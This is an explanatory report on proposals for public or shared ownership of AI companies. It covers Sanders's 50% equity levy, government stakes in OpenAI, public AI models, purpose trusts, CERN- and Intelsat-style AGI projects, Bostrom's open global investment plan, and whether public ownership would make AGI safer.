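Congress would have to approve the spending of that money, and it could choose health care, education or housing instead of direct payments. People would receive the $1,020 only if Congress spent the whole amount on cheques.

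The source of the cash is also unclear. A fund that owns shares can collect dividends or sell shares, but the bill prohibits payouts that would require a sale. Roll Call reported that Sanders expects the money to come from dividends and acknowledged that many AI companies are not yet profitable.

For dividends to cover the full amount, companies worth $14 trillion in total would have to pay out $700 billion a year, half of it to the fund and half to private shareholders. Large US companies typically pay dividends of a little over 1% of their market value. At 1%, the fund would receive $70 billion a year, or about $205 per person.

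The newer developers would contribute even less. *MAGA hates AI, but Trump agrees with Bernie it might be time* (Lichtenberg, 2026) cites a report that OpenAI's internal documents projected a $14 billion loss for 2026. Musk's xAI had an operating loss of $6.4 billion in 2025 on revenue of $3.2 billion. More profitable technology companies often return money to investors through buybacks, which give no cash to shareholders who do not sell.

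Congress could let the fund sell shares, but the public would gradually lose its control. If the fund sold 5% of its holding each year, its stake in a company would fall from 50% to 47.5% after one year and to about 30% after ten. After the first year, the other shareholders could outvote the fund if they acted together.

Sanders's $7 trillion figure depends on which companies are in the fund. Blueprint for Free Speech's *How public good can trump private profit*, published in July 2026, puts the combined value of Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI at about $7.7 trillion. Half of that is $3.85 trillion, but the fund would get less, because Alphabet and Meta earn most of their money from advertising and would keep whatever part of that business counted as non-AI. To reach $7 trillion, the fund would need half of businesses worth $14 trillion, so Sanders's estimate must also include chipmakers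 and cloud companies.

Valuations have also changed a lot since the spring. The Paypers' *OpenAI reportedly in talks for USD 30 bln raise ahead of IPO* puts OpenAI at $852 billion in March 2026 and Anthropic at $965 billion in May. In November, investors valued OpenAI at $1.25 trillion, and Anthropic passed $2 trillion on its first day of trading before its shares slipped. The table recalculates the payment using these figures, assuming the full 5% is available in cash. The third row keeps Alphabet and Meta at their July values.

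| Companies in the fund | Value of the fund | 5% payout | Per US resident |
|---|---|---|---|
| Sanders's estimate, June 2026 | $7 trillion | $350 billion | $1,020 |
| Alphabet, Meta, Anthropic and OpenAI, July 2026 | $3.85 trillion | $193 billion | $560 |
| The same four, with November values for Anthropic and OpenAI | $4.6 trillion | $229 billion | $670 |
| Anthropic and OpenAI only, spring 2026 | $0.9 trillion | $45 billion | $130 |
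| Anthropic and OpenAI only, November 2026 | $1.6 trillion | $81 billion | $240 |

Based on Sanders's estimate, every 10% fall in share prices would cut the annual payment by about $100. In an interview that Newsday carried, Sanders said the public would lose no money "even if there is a bust in the bubble". He is right that the Treasury could not lose an investment, because it would pay nothing for the shares. But people who had come to rely on the payments would be worse off if those payments shrank.

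### Norway and Alaska

Sanders models his proposal on the funds of Norway and Alaska. Both governments built their funds from resources they already owned or controlled, and Tad DeHaven of the libertarian Cato Institute contrasts this with Sanders's proposal in Leddy's *Sanders calls for tax on ‘systemically important AI activity,’ payable in equity*.

This difference also affects risk. Oil brings in cash, which a fund can invest wherever it likes. Norway's fund, worth more than $2 trillion (Gioino, 2026, *Bernie Sanders wants Americans to own a piece of AI*), owns small parts of thousands of companies outside Norway, so a crash in one industry would leave most of its money intact. Sanders's fund would have all its money in one American industry and could hardly spread the risk without selling shares.

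Norway is also more cautious about spending. Reason's *Bernie Sanders' AI Wealth Fund Bill Shows That He Doesn't Understand AI* (2026) notes that Norwegian lawmakers may spend no more than 3% of the fund a year. Under the same limit, a $7 trillion American fund could pay out at most $210 billion a year, or about $610 per person.

Alaska's fund is the closer model for direct payments. Its dividend for 2026 is $1,200, according to Schena, who studies sovereign wealth funds. The fund holds $91 billion for a state of about 740,000 people, or about $123,000 per resident. Sanders's fund would hold about $20,500 per American. Alaska's fund has six times as much per person but pays a similar amount, largely because the state also uses it to support the state budget. Congress might be just as tempted to use Sanders's fund to support the federal budget.

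### The talks between OpenAI and the Trump administration

Sam Altman suggested to the Trump administration in early 2025 that the government take stakes in AI companies, more than a year before Sanders's bill, according to Miami Herald's *Trump signals interest in US owning stakes in top AI labs*. In April 2026, OpenAI publicly proposed a "public wealth fund" that would give every citizen a share in AI-driven growth. On June 5, President Trump told reporters he had discussed a partnership with the companies and that it would make the American people "rich". His remarks surprised some of the leading companies, according to Washington Examiner's *Trump blindsided some AI companies with government equity talk* (2026).

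In July, OpenAI's talks about giving the Trump administration a 5% stake in the company were at an early stage, according to The Irish Times' *OpenAI proposes handing Trump administration 5% stake* (2026). Altman also suggested that other leading developers give similar stakes to a government-run fund, according to Mint's *‘Maybe I should do it’*.

At OpenAI's November valuation, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. A fund that paid out 5% of that each year would give each American about $9. If Alphabet, Meta and Anthropic also gave 5% stakes, the yearly payment per person would be about $56 at July's values. Sanders told his interviewer that people like Altman and Trump might hope to "buy off the public" with a 5% stake.

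The administration has not decided what it would do with the shares. Fortune (2026), citing Semafor, reports that Commerce Secretary Howard Lutnick favours a sovereign wealth fund, while Treasury Secretary Scott Bessent would put the shares into Trump Accounts, a new kind of investment account for children.

A 5% stake would probably bring little control. Trump's usual example is the Intel stake, for which the government paid $8.9 billion and got no seat on the board. Intel's shares had risen by nearly 400% by July 2026, according to Axios' *OpenAI courts Trump administration as its latest investor* (2026). Government stakes can also lose money. During the financial crisis, the government put nearly $50 billion into General Motors for about 60% of the company and lost roughly $10 billion, according to Fortune (2025).

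OpenAI's investors were sceptical of the offer, and some told Axios that it looked like a publicity stunt. In the Council on Foreign Relations podcast episode *Why Washington Is Considering a Stake in OpenAI*, Patterson and Mallaby mentioned theories that Altman wanted to befriend Trump or win government contracts. David Sacks, Trump's former AI adviser, wrote that nationalising AI would speed up a fusion of corporations and government and could leave Americans with a Chinese-style "social credit system". This concern is serious if the government directs how AI companies use their models, but much less so if it only holds a 5% stake without a board seat.

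Axios expects a deal to need an act of Congress, because the Intel stake relied on an existing law that subsidises chipmakers. The administration may disagree. CBS News' *The Trump administration owns stakes in 41 private businesses* quotes DeHaven's complaint that the administration built up those stakes without congressional approval.

The talks have not yet produced a public agreement. When TIME asked Trump whether the government might take stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic, he answered "I might", according to CoinGape's *Donald Trump Says US Government Might Take Stakes in OpenAI and Anthropic*. In July, a person familiar with the matter had told Reuters that Anthropic had held no such discussions. By late November, Trump was also talking about a stake in Nvidia, though Mint found no sign of a decision.

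### Property rights

Whether a court would consider Sanders's levy confiscation depends partly on whether it counts as a tax. American courts rarely treat taxes as seizures that require compensation, so Sanders has good reason to write the transfer into the tax code. But the Constitution requires Congress to divide "direct" taxes, such as taxes on property, among the states by population, which this bill does not do. The bill describes the tax as an excise, meaning a tax on an activity. Companies would probably argue that a demand for half their stock is actually a tax on property.

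Axios points out that many of the affected shareholders are ordinary people with retirement accounts or public pensions. Someone with $10,000 in the affected shares would lose $5,000 at once and need about five years of full payments to make it up. But most Americans own less than that in AI stocks, and the wealthiest tenth of households own most of the stock market. If the payments came close to Sanders's estimate, most people would probably gain. Foreign shareholders would lose half their holdings and receive no payments.

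### Investment

Economists have long known that a one-time tax on existing wealth need not discourage new investment, because the factories or computers already exist and the tax doesn't change what the next ones will earn. But investors have to believe that the government won't take more later, and Sanders's bill takes a matching share every time a company issues stock.

Suppose a company is worth $100 billion after paying the tax, and the fund and private shareholders own $50 billion each. The company sells $10 billion of new shares to build a data centre that is worth exactly what it cost. The company is now worth $110 billion, and the fund gets enough free shares to keep its half, $55 billion. The new investors will insist on shares worth the $10 billion they paid. That leaves $45 billion for the earlier private shareholders, who have lost $5 billion. They would break even only if the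 data centre were worth $20 billion, twice its cost.

A company that paid for the data centre with a loan or past profits would avoid this loss. The rule would therefore do little harm to Alphabet, which has large profits, but a lot of harm to younger developers that rely on selling shares. Congress could fix this by having the fund pay for its new shares, or by letting the fund's stake shrink when a company raised money. Either change would leave the original transfer in place.

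The $200 million threshold would also cause problems. A robotics company with $199 million in sales would owe nothing, while one with $201 million would owe half its stock. Investors might sell a company early or keep it small to stay under the threshold. A tax that rose gradually with sales would avoid the sudden jump.

American Action Forum also expects companies to use the government's directors to lobby for rules that keep out competitors. This could happen, but the fund would own half of every company above the threshold, so it would have less reason to favour one large developer over another than a government that owned shares in only a few. New companies would be at greater risk, because the fund would own nothing in them until they passed the threshold.

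Slower investment also has some appeal for Sanders, who said of AI in his office's announcement that the American people "must have the ability to slow it down". Someone who thinks AI is advancing too fast may welcome a rule that makes new data centres harder to finance, although a rule aimed at the most dangerous models would be more precise.

### Relocation

A company could not escape the tax just by moving its legal headquarters to Ireland. US tax law would treat a foreign company that bought an American AI developer as American if the developer's old shareholders owned more than half of the buyer. The same would apply if the buyer's managers were mainly in the United States and at least a quarter of its staff, pay, assets or income was there. There is an exception for a buyer with substantial business in its own country.

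These rules would stop a company from moving abroad on paper, but they could not stop researchers from starting their next company in London or Abu Dhabi. Moving would also be hard for the largest developers, because they depend on American data centres and staff. The tax would probably affect where people founded new companies more than whether existing ones moved.

### Where the bill stands

The bill's number in the US Senate is S. 4825. BillTrack50, a legislation-tracking service, lists Sanders as the only sponsor. The last action it lists is the bill's referral to the Senate Finance Committee on the day he introduced it. Roll Call judged the bill unlikely to pass a Republican Congress.

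Democrats won control of Congress in the November midterms, but the bill will lapse when the current Congress ends in January 2027, so Sanders would have to introduce it again. Trump could veto it if Congress passed it. The new Congress may also pay more attention to Trump's own interest in government stakes, since CBS News reports that some Democrats want to investigate the shares his administration already holds.

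## What other forms of public or shared ownership have been proposed?

Sanders's fund would take a 50% stake in companies that private investors have already built. Under other proposals, governments would build their own AI models, trustees would hold the companies, allied countries would develop AGI together under a treaty, or people around the world would buy shares in the companies. Proposals that need less taxpayer money tend to give the public less control.

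### Public AI

A government can provide public AI without taking anything from existing companies. It funds its own models, data or computing power and offers them alongside the private ones, much as a public broadcaster competes with commercial channels. The Public AI Network (2024), which campaigns for the idea, set three conditions in a white paper: everyone must be able to use the system free or at cost, the public must have ultimate control over it, and the funding must prevent anyone from taking it private later.

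The white paper divides AI into layers and proposes public funding for each. The most expensive layer is computing power, which universities and small firms struggle to afford. The next layer is data, especially the carefully written examples that AI companies buy from experts. Above that are models, such as Sweden's GPT-SW3 and Singapore's SEA-LION, which specialises in Southeast Asian languages. The top layers are applications and auditing, and the white paper's example of a public auditor is the UK's AI Safety Institute. In 2024 the network listed no public collection of expert data and no public marketplace for applications.

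A single public utility could also combine these layers and serve people directly, as the US Postal Service and the BBC do in their own fields. The network knew of no such utility for AI. It also wants governments to pay for services that companies neglect, such as a free medical adviser. Hospitals might be more willing to share records with a public project than with a business.

Running a model costs money every time someone uses it, so a public model needs a steady income as well as a budget for building it. The network suggests fees that cover costs, with subsidies for people who can't pay. It also describes a problem for public developers who have no public computers to run their models on. They have to publish the weights for anyone to be able to use the model. Private hosting companies can then charge for running it, while the developers still depend on grants. A government that pays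 for a model but not for the computers to run it may therefore end up subsidising cloud companies.

The Schneier on Security essay that criticised Sanders's fund recommends public AI instead, along with an energy tax to make AI companies pay for the disruption they cause. It suggests that AI billionaires are open to a public stake because they expect the government to protect its investment with favourable policies, which would be worth more to them than the shares they gave up. Building its own model would not give the government a share price to protect.

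### What governments have built so far

The main US programme is the National AI Research Resource, which gives researchers access to computing power, data and models. According to GovExec (2026), it began as a pilot in January 2024 with Nvidia, OpenAI and Microsoft among its partners, and the National Science Foundation (NSF) is now making it permanent. Bruch (2026) reported that NSF has awarded the San Diego Supercomputer Center $35 million over five years to run an operations centre. According to NSF, the centre will run a national portal and coordinate the organisations that supply the resources. The award of $7 million a year therefore pays mostly for coordination, and researchers will still depend partly on the companies that public AI is meant to compete with.

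The European Union is spending far more. It is setting up 19 "AI factories", large computing sites with up to 25,000 advanced chips each, according to CEPS's *EU Plans for AI (Giga)Factories* (2025). In July 2026 it invited bids for up to seven "gigafactories". According to the Digital Skills and Jobs Platform (2026), an EU website, the EU could give up to four smaller projects €500 million each and up to three larger ones €1 billion each, up to €5 billion in total. Member states would match that, and the EU expects the combined €10 billion to attract another €20 billion from private investors.

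EuroHPC JU's *Call for tenders for the selection of Artificial Intelligence Gigafactory Consortia* (2026) requires each gigafactory to have at least three to four times as many top-end chips as the most powerful AI factories. If those factories have 25,000 chips, a gigafactory would need at least 75,000 to 100,000.

*The EuroHPC Joint Undertaking launches the AI Gigafactories Call* (2026), from the EU's supercomputing body, EuroHPC JU, describes the gigafactories as led by industry. Groups of companies, investors and public bodies would build and run them, and governments would buy computing time in advance. Taxpayers would cover about a third of the cost and get access, but the public would not own most of the gigafactories, and control would depend on who led each group.

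Construction is also some way off. Bids to build the larger sites were due on December 3, 2026, and EuroHPC JU has moved the deadline for the smaller ones to February 2027 because some governments had not finished their budget procedures. The winners would have up to 18 months after signing to start operating. The whole €30 billion is less than a twentieth of what Anthropic alone has committed to spend. CEPS, a Brussels think tank, asks in the subtitle of its publication whether the sites will turn out to be "cathedrals in the desert".

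Switzerland has gone furthest in building a public model. In September 2025, two public universities and the national supercomputing centre released Apertus in versions with 8 billion and 70 billion parameters (weights). They also published its training data and code, so anyone can check how they made it. Swisscom (2025), the telecoms company that helped pay for it, reported that the public supercomputer Alps contributed more than 10 million GPU hours to Apertus and related research. A GPU hour is one chip working for one hour. A European AI factory with 25,000 similar chips could supply 10 million GPU hours in about 17 days.

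Ten million chip-hours is a small amount by the standards of the leading companies. If the chips rent for $2 to $3 an hour, those hours would cost $20 million to $30 million. Google spent an estimated $190 million training Gemini Ultra in 2023, and training has become much more expensive since.

Apertus is still useful. CSCS (2026), the supercomputing centre, announced version 1.5 in July 2026 and plans regular updates. The new version can handle images as well as text, work through problems in steps and read longer documents, according to Public AI's *With 1.5x the love, from Switzerland* (2026). The public can use it through Public AI's online service. EPFL, one of the two universities, describes in *Apertus powers in-house AI translation for Ticino* how a local company adapted the smaller model to translate documents for the canton of Ticino. Translation doesn't need the most capable model,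 and the canton can keep its documents on its own computers.

Public AI best suits people who want an affordable service that is open to inspection. It does much less for people who worry about who will control AGI, because if the public model trails the private ones, companies still make the important decisions.

The government could close the gap by buying a leading developer after a crash. Schneier and Sanders (2026) argue in *If the Markets Reject OpenAI and Anthropic, the US Should Nationalize Them* that it could then align the companies' models with democratic values instead of profit. (Sanders here is the data scientist Nathan Sanders, not the senator.) Investors have not rejected either company so far, and both raised money in November. Even after a crash, the government would have to honour or renegotiate the companies' contracts for computing power.

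### Purpose trusts

In an ordinary trust, trustees manage property for particular people, who can sue if the trustees misuse it. A purpose trust serves a stated aim instead, and the law usually assigns an official or a named enforcer to hold the trustees to that aim. A company owned by a purpose trust has no shareholders pressing for dividends, and the trustees can sell it only if the trust's terms allow it.

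In August 2026, Jacobin's *Put AI Under Social Ownership for Social Purposes* argued for putting AI companies into such trusts instead of giving the government a controlling interest. It agreed with Sanders that private investors should not control AI, but doubted that a large government stake would bring the changes he wants while the very rich have so much influence over American politics. Trump's interest in government stakes was another reason for doubt. Trusts would allow several visions of AI to coexist. One trust might own a developer that works on medical research, and another might own a developer that makes tools for teachers. Under a single public fund, a hostile government could change the policy of every company by replacing one set of managers.

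Someone still has to put the shares into the trust. Founders sometimes give them away. In 2022, the family that owned the clothing company Patagonia put all of the company's voting stock into a purpose trust. Investors who have just paid hundreds of billions of dollars for shares in AI companies are unlikely to do the same, so the state would have to buy the shares or take them through a tax. A tax like Sanders's would raise the same constitutional questions whether a fund or a trust received the stock.

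A purpose trust can help govern an AI company with little public involvement. At Anthropic, a purpose trust under Delaware law elects most of the board, and its trustees choose their own successors without any vote by the public. A trust could reserve places for outsiders, such as the workers whom Jacobin called possibly the largest stakeholders in AI's future, but whoever set up the trust would still have to decide which outsiders to include.

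The wording of the purpose matters just as much. A broad aim such as "benefiting humanity" would let trustees defend almost any decision, including a risky release. A narrow aim would be easier to enforce but could be out of date within a few years because AI changes so quickly. Separate trusts would also find it hard to act together. If one trust's company delayed a dangerous model, a company with a different purpose could release its own.

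### A CERN for AGI

Several governments could own an AGI project together. Supporters often mention CERN, whose member states built the Large Hadron Collider. Each member has one vote on CERN's council and contributes to the budget roughly in line with its national income.

Bostrom thinks an AGI project like CERN could be fairer than an American one and more acceptable to other great powers. His main worry is security. CERN publishes its research, but an AGI laboratory might have to keep its models secret until they were safe to release. Its staff would come from many countries, perhaps with diplomatic protection, and any of them might steal code or weights.

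Cost would be another obstacle. CERN's budget is a little over a billion Swiss francs a year. Anthropic spent about $17.5 billion in the third quarter of 2026, so CERN's annual budget would cover less than two weeks of that spending. A CERN for AGI would need far more public money than any research collaboration has had, and Bostrom doubts it could keep up with private companies even with that money.

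The project also would not stop others from building AGI. To do that, governments would have to agree to close or restrict their own countries' developers, which Bostrom considers unlikely at present. Without such an agreement, the government-funded project would just compete with the other developers.

### How Intelsat shared votes and costs

Intelsat, the international organisation that built the first global network of communications satellites, tied votes to money. Forethought's *Intelsat as a Model for International AGI Governance* (2025) covers its history. In the early 1960s, the telephone monopoly AT&T planned its own satellite system, which would mainly have served rich countries. The US government wanted to reach poorer countries before they turned communist, and it didn't want AT&T negotiating with foreign governments. Congress set up a private company, COMSAT, to build a worldwide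 system with other countries. Telephone and telegraph companies owned half of COMSAT and the general public owned the other half. The president appointed three of its 15 directors.

The United States, Canada, Japan, Australia and a group of European countries signed an interim agreement in 1964 to set up Intelsat, a shared satellite system. Each member's share depended on its expected use of the system, which the negotiators estimated from international telephone traffic. A country with 5% of the traffic would contribute about 5% of the capital and have about 5% of the votes. It would also pay for the satellite time it used and receive a return on its investment. Members could use all of Intelsat's inventions and technical data for free.

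This formula gave the United States about 60% of the votes and guaranteed that its share would never fall below 50.5%. But for 14 kinds of important decision, the US also needed the support of other members with at least 12.5% of the votes. Canada, Japan and Australia had only 8.5% between them, so at least one European country had to agree. If there was still no agreement after 60 days, the threshold fell to 8.5% for some decisions, including those on budgets, contracts and launches, so the US could go ahead with the support of only those three countries. In practice, most votes were unanimous.

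Intelsat launched its first satellite in 1965 and reached every inhabited continent in 1969, in time to broadcast the moon landing. The Europeans had accepted American dominance on the condition that members would renegotiate the terms later. Under the permanent agreement, which took effect in 1973, the US could have no more than 40% of the votes, however much it used the system, and COMSAT gradually gave up managing Intelsat.

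Competition eventually ended the arrangement. Intelsat could not charge poor countries more than rich ones, so when rival satellites and undersea cables pushed prices down in rich countries, it had to cut them everywhere. The end of the Cold War also gave the United States less reason to subsidise communications in poor countries. Intelsat became a private company in 2001.

### An Intelsat for AGI

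Forethought, a research organisation, thinks early negotiations over AGI could move as quickly as Intelsat's did. Intelsat took only two years to set up because a small group of allies signed an interim deal and left the hardest questions for later. An AGI project could also use contractors, as Intelsat did when it bought its satellites from private companies.

Other conditions have changed since the 1960s, when the US government had a monopoly on American rockets and had developed much of the satellite technology. Private companies now own nearly all the AI chips. AGI would also have more military uses than satellites did, so governments would be more reluctant to share it. But the United States now depends on allies for essential equipment, including chips from Taiwan and chipmaking machines from the Netherlands. Those countries could demand better terms than the Europeans got in 1964,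 although harder bargaining would take longer.

Forethought's *What an international project to develop AGI should look like* (2026) turns these ideas into a draft treaty. The founding members would be the United States, the UK, Canada, Australia, New Zealand, the Netherlands, Japan, South Korea and Germany. They would invest in the project and hire one or more companies to do the work. Members would promise not to train models outside the project using more than 10²⁷ arithmetic operations without the project's approval. That limit is 100 times the threshold in Sanders's bill.

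The United States would own 52% of the project, and the other eight founders would together own 15%. Another 10% would go to all countries that followed the rules, half split equally and half by population. The project would sell the remaining 23% in stages to other countries, companies and individuals, but only countries could vote. Most decisions would need a simple majority, so the United States could make them alone. Major decisions, such as when to release a model, would need two-thirds of the votes.

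A two-thirds voting threshold protects other countries less than it seems to. The founders would have 67% between them, just enough to outvote everyone else. Shares bought by companies and individuals would carry no votes, so if they bought the whole 23% for sale, the United States would have 52 of the remaining 77 percentage points, or 67.5%, enough to make major decisions alone. The main proposal prevents this by also requiring the agreement of two-thirds of the founding members (six of the nine), but the draft treaty leaves that requirement out.

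Countries outside the founding group would receive small stakes without paying for them. If every country qualified, Nigeria would receive about 0.17% of the project. The American stake would be roughly 200 times as large per person, though the United States would have paid for it. Forethought concedes that such a small founding group is unjust to most of the world but defends it as perhaps the only feasible way for several countries to share control.

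The United States could also break the treaty and seize the project once it had AGI, which is when the treaty would be most valuable and the United States would have the strongest reason to break it. To make a seizure harder, half the data centres would be in other founding countries, and leaders of all the founding members would have switches to shut them down. The project would also encrypt the weights so that nobody could use them without the consent of two-thirds of the founders. Nobody has shown that such safeguards would work against a government that controlled half the computers and employed many of the engineers.

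### Open global investment

Bostrom would leave AGI to companies and try to spread their ownership around the world. Under his proposal, the companies would encourage people and institutions in many countries to buy their shares. Governments would make it harder for anyone to seize the companies. The companies would strengthen their own governance, for example with boards that met more often and had more resources for oversight. They would operate under government rules for responsible AI, perhaps in partnership with the government. Countries could add international agreements as these became possible.

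In Bostrom's main example, a single American company, "AGI Corp", leads the field. Foreigners, including people in rival countries, can buy its shares, perhaps with a cap of 20% for any one country. The plan also works with several competing companies, and he doesn't say which version he prefers.

Bostrom considers the plan practical because much of it already exists. Investors would provide the money, and courts have long experience with shareholders' rights, whereas a new treaty organisation might take years to set up. Company executives and investors would resist the plan less than they would resist nationalisation, and influential people abroad who owned shares would have a reason to want the company to succeed. He hopes this would make rival countries slightly less eager to race but doesn't expect them to give up their own projects.

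Bostrom would have charities that aim to benefit humanity buy a large part of AGI Corp, which could itself be a public benefit corporation. Unlike a pure nonprofit, the company could sell shares to pay for data centres, which is a practical advantage. People abroad could also buy voting shares, whereas a nonprofit's directors normally answer to no shareholders.

He also argues that a national project would be less inclusive than it sounds. Nationalisation in the US would exclude the 95.8% of the world's population who are not American, and even Americans might have little control. During the Second World War, only a few members of Congress knew about the Manhattan Project, which built the atomic bomb, and Harry Truman learned of it only after he became president.

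Bostrom measures this with the Gini coefficient, a measure of inequality that runs from 0, when everyone has the same, to 1, when one person has everything. It is about 0.89 for the world's wealth, and he estimates 0.90 to 0.92 for share ownership. If a fraction *f* of people own equal parts of something and everyone else owns nothing, the coefficient is 1 − *f*. An AGI project owned equally by all Americans and nobody else would have a coefficient of 1 − 0.042, or about 0.96, so open investment would be more equal by this measure.

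Open investment spreads ownership across more countries than the American project does, but concentrates more of it among the very rich. The richest 1% of people own almost half the world's wealth, so they would own almost half the company if everyone invested the same proportion of their wealth. In the American project, no 1% of the world's population could own more than about 24% (1 ÷ 4.2).

### Buying shares with unequal wealth

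Suppose a village of 100 people has $10 million in wealth, divided as in the table. Everyone invests a tenth of their wealth in an AI company, which raises $1 million and later pays out $20 million. The table compares what each person receives with what they would receive if everyone had an equal share.

| People | Wealth of each | Payout to each, shares in proportion to wealth | Payout to each, equal shares |
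|---|---|---|---|
| 1 | $4.5 million | $9 million | $200,000 |
| 9 | $400,000 | $800,000 | $200,000 |
| 40 | $45,000 | $90,000 | $200,000 |
| 50 | $2,000 | $4,000 | $200,000 |

Ninety of the 100 would do better with equal shares. If each share carries one vote, the richest person and any two of the next nine have 53% of the votes and can control the company, whereas with equal shares a majority takes 51 people. The real world is more unequal than this village, whose Gini coefficient is 0.83, and people who own almost nothing can rarely afford to invest a tenth of what they have.

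Equal shares also have a problem, because someone has to pay for them. If everyone contributed equally, each person would pay $10,000, five times what half the village owns. A government or a donor would have to pay for most people's shares, or the state would have to take shares from the existing owners, as Sanders proposes. Open investment raises the money without either step.

A tax can make up some of the difference. If the village took 25% of the payout and divided it equally, everyone would receive $50,000, and each of the poorest 50 would have $53,000 in total. Bostrom expects taxes to spread the gains from AGI in a similar way. But he acknowledges that most of the tax on a company goes to the country where it is incorporated. The poor in other countries would therefore depend on foreign aid, on their own governments' taxes on local shareholders, or on institutions that bought shares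 for them. He sees this as a reason for other countries to prefer an Intelsat for AGI, which could exempt their profits from American tax.

### Founders, early investors and government promises

Open investment would also protect the fortunes of founders and early investors, and people who believe that AI companies are endangering everyone object to that. Anthropic's founders and early investors had already made most of their gains by the time the public could buy its shares on the stock market.

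Defenders of the plan can reply that the founders and investors followed the rules of the time, and that changing the rules afterwards would be unfair. Bostrom wants governments to rule out nationalisation and special punitive taxes on AGI companies, but they could still raise taxes on all very large fortunes. These replies address the complaint about money better than the one about power. Ordinary investors can now buy shares in Anthropic and in xAI's owner, SpaceX, as Bostrom wanted, but the companies' founders still have most of the votes.

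Foreign investors would also need to trust the US government not to seize the company once it became extremely valuable. Bostrom suggests laws and treaties that protect their property. A more drastic measure would be to design data centres that run only while enough foreign governments keep sending a coded signal, so that a large group of them could shut the centres down by stopping the signal. A US government that considered AGI essential to national security would probably refuse this. Since Bostrom published his plan in 2025, Sanders's bill and Trump's talk of government stakes have also made US promises not to seize the company harder to believe.

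Bostrom recognises that people without shares in an enormously rich AGI company might come to resent it. Partly for that reason, he would like states, pension funds and perhaps a UN-controlled fund to own some of the company. His plan would come closer to public ownership as they bought more of it.

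## Would public ownership make AGI safer?

Public ownership could make AGI safer if the new owners wanted more caution than private shareholders do and had the power to insist on it. But a government may want the profits or want to beat a rival country, and a formal right to control a company sometimes gives an owner little control in practice.

### What a public owner could change

A public owner that weighs harm to its citizens has a reason to pay for safety tests that private shareholders would skip. That reason would be weaker if the public came to rely on the company's dividends.

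A public owner with enough votes could also veto a release, although the US government can delay one without owning any shares. The government delayed OpenAI's GPT-5.6 days before news broke of the company's offer of a 5% stake, according to Tom's Hardware's *OpenAI mulling giving US gov't a 5% stake in the company*. An owner could veto more than a regulator could, such as a training run or a model that the company uses only internally.

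But votes don't guarantee control. In November 2023, OpenAI's nonprofit board used its formal power to dismiss Sam Altman as chief executive. He returned within days because Microsoft and most of the staff wanted him back. A Harvard Law Review chapter, *Artificial Intelligence*, suggests that OpenAI may have already moved far from its original commitments by then. The staff of a nationalised developer could put similar pressure on a government by threatening to leave for a foreign rival.

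Directors also see things that outsiders don't, such as failed safety tests and arguments among the staff about whether a model is ready. A regulator knows only what the law makes a company disclose, but the law can require a lot. The US nuclear regulator keeps its own inspectors at every working nuclear power plant, though it doesn't own the plants.

Public ownership might also slow the race between companies. In *Keep The Future Human*, the physicist Anthony Aguirre describes a handful of huge private companies racing towards AGI with little regulation or outside oversight. If two companies each want six more months of testing but fear that the other will release first, an owner of both could tell them to wait. A regulator could impose the same delay. Merging the companies would end the race between them, but it would also leave nobody outside the merged company with the skill to spot its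 mistakes.

### Owning and regulating the same company

A government that owns part of an AI company loses money when it restricts that company. The Next Web's *US officials have discussed taking government stakes in AI companies* describes such a government as both shareholder and referee. Angela Huyue Zhang, a law professor quoted by Blueprint for Free Speech, expects a government in this position to hesitate over safety, competition and content rules. The US government already has a similar conflict at Intel. It is the company's largest shareholder and also decides which chips American companies may export.

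The size of the stake matters a great deal. At OpenAI's November valuation of $1.25 trillion, a 5% stake would be worth $62.5 billion. If a new safety rule cut the value of AI companies by 10%, that stake would lose about $6 billion, less than a thousandth of annual federal spending. Sanders's $7 trillion fund would lose $700 billion, and the yearly payment to each American would fall by about $100. Voters would notice the cut, and politicians would know that before they voted on the rule.

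Regulators may treat public owners leniently even when the regulators have no money at stake. *When Governments Regulate Governments* (Konisky and Teodoro, 2016) used US environmental records to compare publicly owned facilities with similar private ones. The data covered more than 3,000 power plants and 1,000 hospitals from 2000 to 2011, and more than 4,200 water utilities from 2010 to 2013, according to Indiana University's *Government agencies less likely than private to comply with environmental regulations* (2015).

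| Outcome | Public facilities compared with similar private ones |
|---|---|
| Power plants and hospitals: breaking clean air rules | 9% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: high-priority violations | 20% more likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: a punitive sanction after a violation | 1% less likely |
| Power plants and hospitals: a fine after a violation | 20% less likely |
| Water utilities: health violations | 14% more |
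| Water utilities: monitoring violations | 29% more likely |
| Water utilities: formal enforcement after a violation | 3% less likely |

The gap in monitoring violations is the most worrying for AI, because if a utility doesn't test its water, nobody knows whether it's safe to drink. Two of the three gaps in punishment are tiny.

Teodoro and Konisky (2015), in *Environmental Regulation*, explain why the usual threats work badly on public bodies. The public that the regulator serves ends up paying any fine. A threat of closure is rarely believable; in their example, the Environmental Protection Agency could hardly put the US Navy out of business. Public managers also need political support to raise money for repairs, which partly explains why they break the rules more often than private managers. A profitable state-owned AI company might have less trouble raising money. But threats against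 it would probably be even less believable, because the federal government would be regulating its own company, whereas most public utilities belong to cities and other local bodies.

Konisky told Indiana University that privatisation can reduce accountability, and that stronger incentives and more help for public agencies might also work. He doesn't conclude that governments should sell their utilities.

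### Schneier's case against a public shareholding

Bruce Schneier and the data scientist Nathan Sanders published the fullest version of this objection on Schneier on Security in June 2026, in reply to Senator Sanders's plan for a 50% stake. They share his two goals, public influence over AI and a public share of the money, but think one shareholding can't serve both. If the chipmaker Nvidia grew from $5 trillion to $10 trillion, the public fund's holding in it would double in value. They expect the fund's managers to support chip sales as eagerly as any private investor would. They also expect the government to remove regulations, suppress competition and push people to adopt AI whether or not it suits the task.

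They offer two precedents. Norway's sovereign wealth fund owns shares in oil companies but does not seem to have made them greener, and the government's dependence on those companies has held back its climate policy. American public pension funds also own a lot of stock, but their legal duty to earn returns overrides any wish to steer companies towards the public good.

Schneier and Nathan Sanders would pursue the two goals separately. They would raise money through taxes, perhaps Senator Elizabeth Warren's proposed tax on the energy data centres use or a tax on the amount of text models process. To gain influence, they want a "public option" for AI, good enough that private companies would have to match it to win customers.

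Senator Sanders could answer that a government can become just as dependent on taxes. An energy tax raises more money as data centres use more power, so a government that relied on it would have a reason to welcome more data centres. Norway taxes oil companies' profits at 78% and would depend on those companies even if its fund owned none of their shares. The political scientist Shaoguang Wang writes in *Regulating Death at Coalmines* (2006) that many local governments in China relied on taxes from small coal mines to pay for basic services and their officials' salaries. They often ignored safety violations to keep the money coming in.

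Pension funds are also a weaker comparison than they seem, because their trustees must put returns first, whereas Sanders's bill would protect the public's directors from lawsuits for putting safety ahead of profit.

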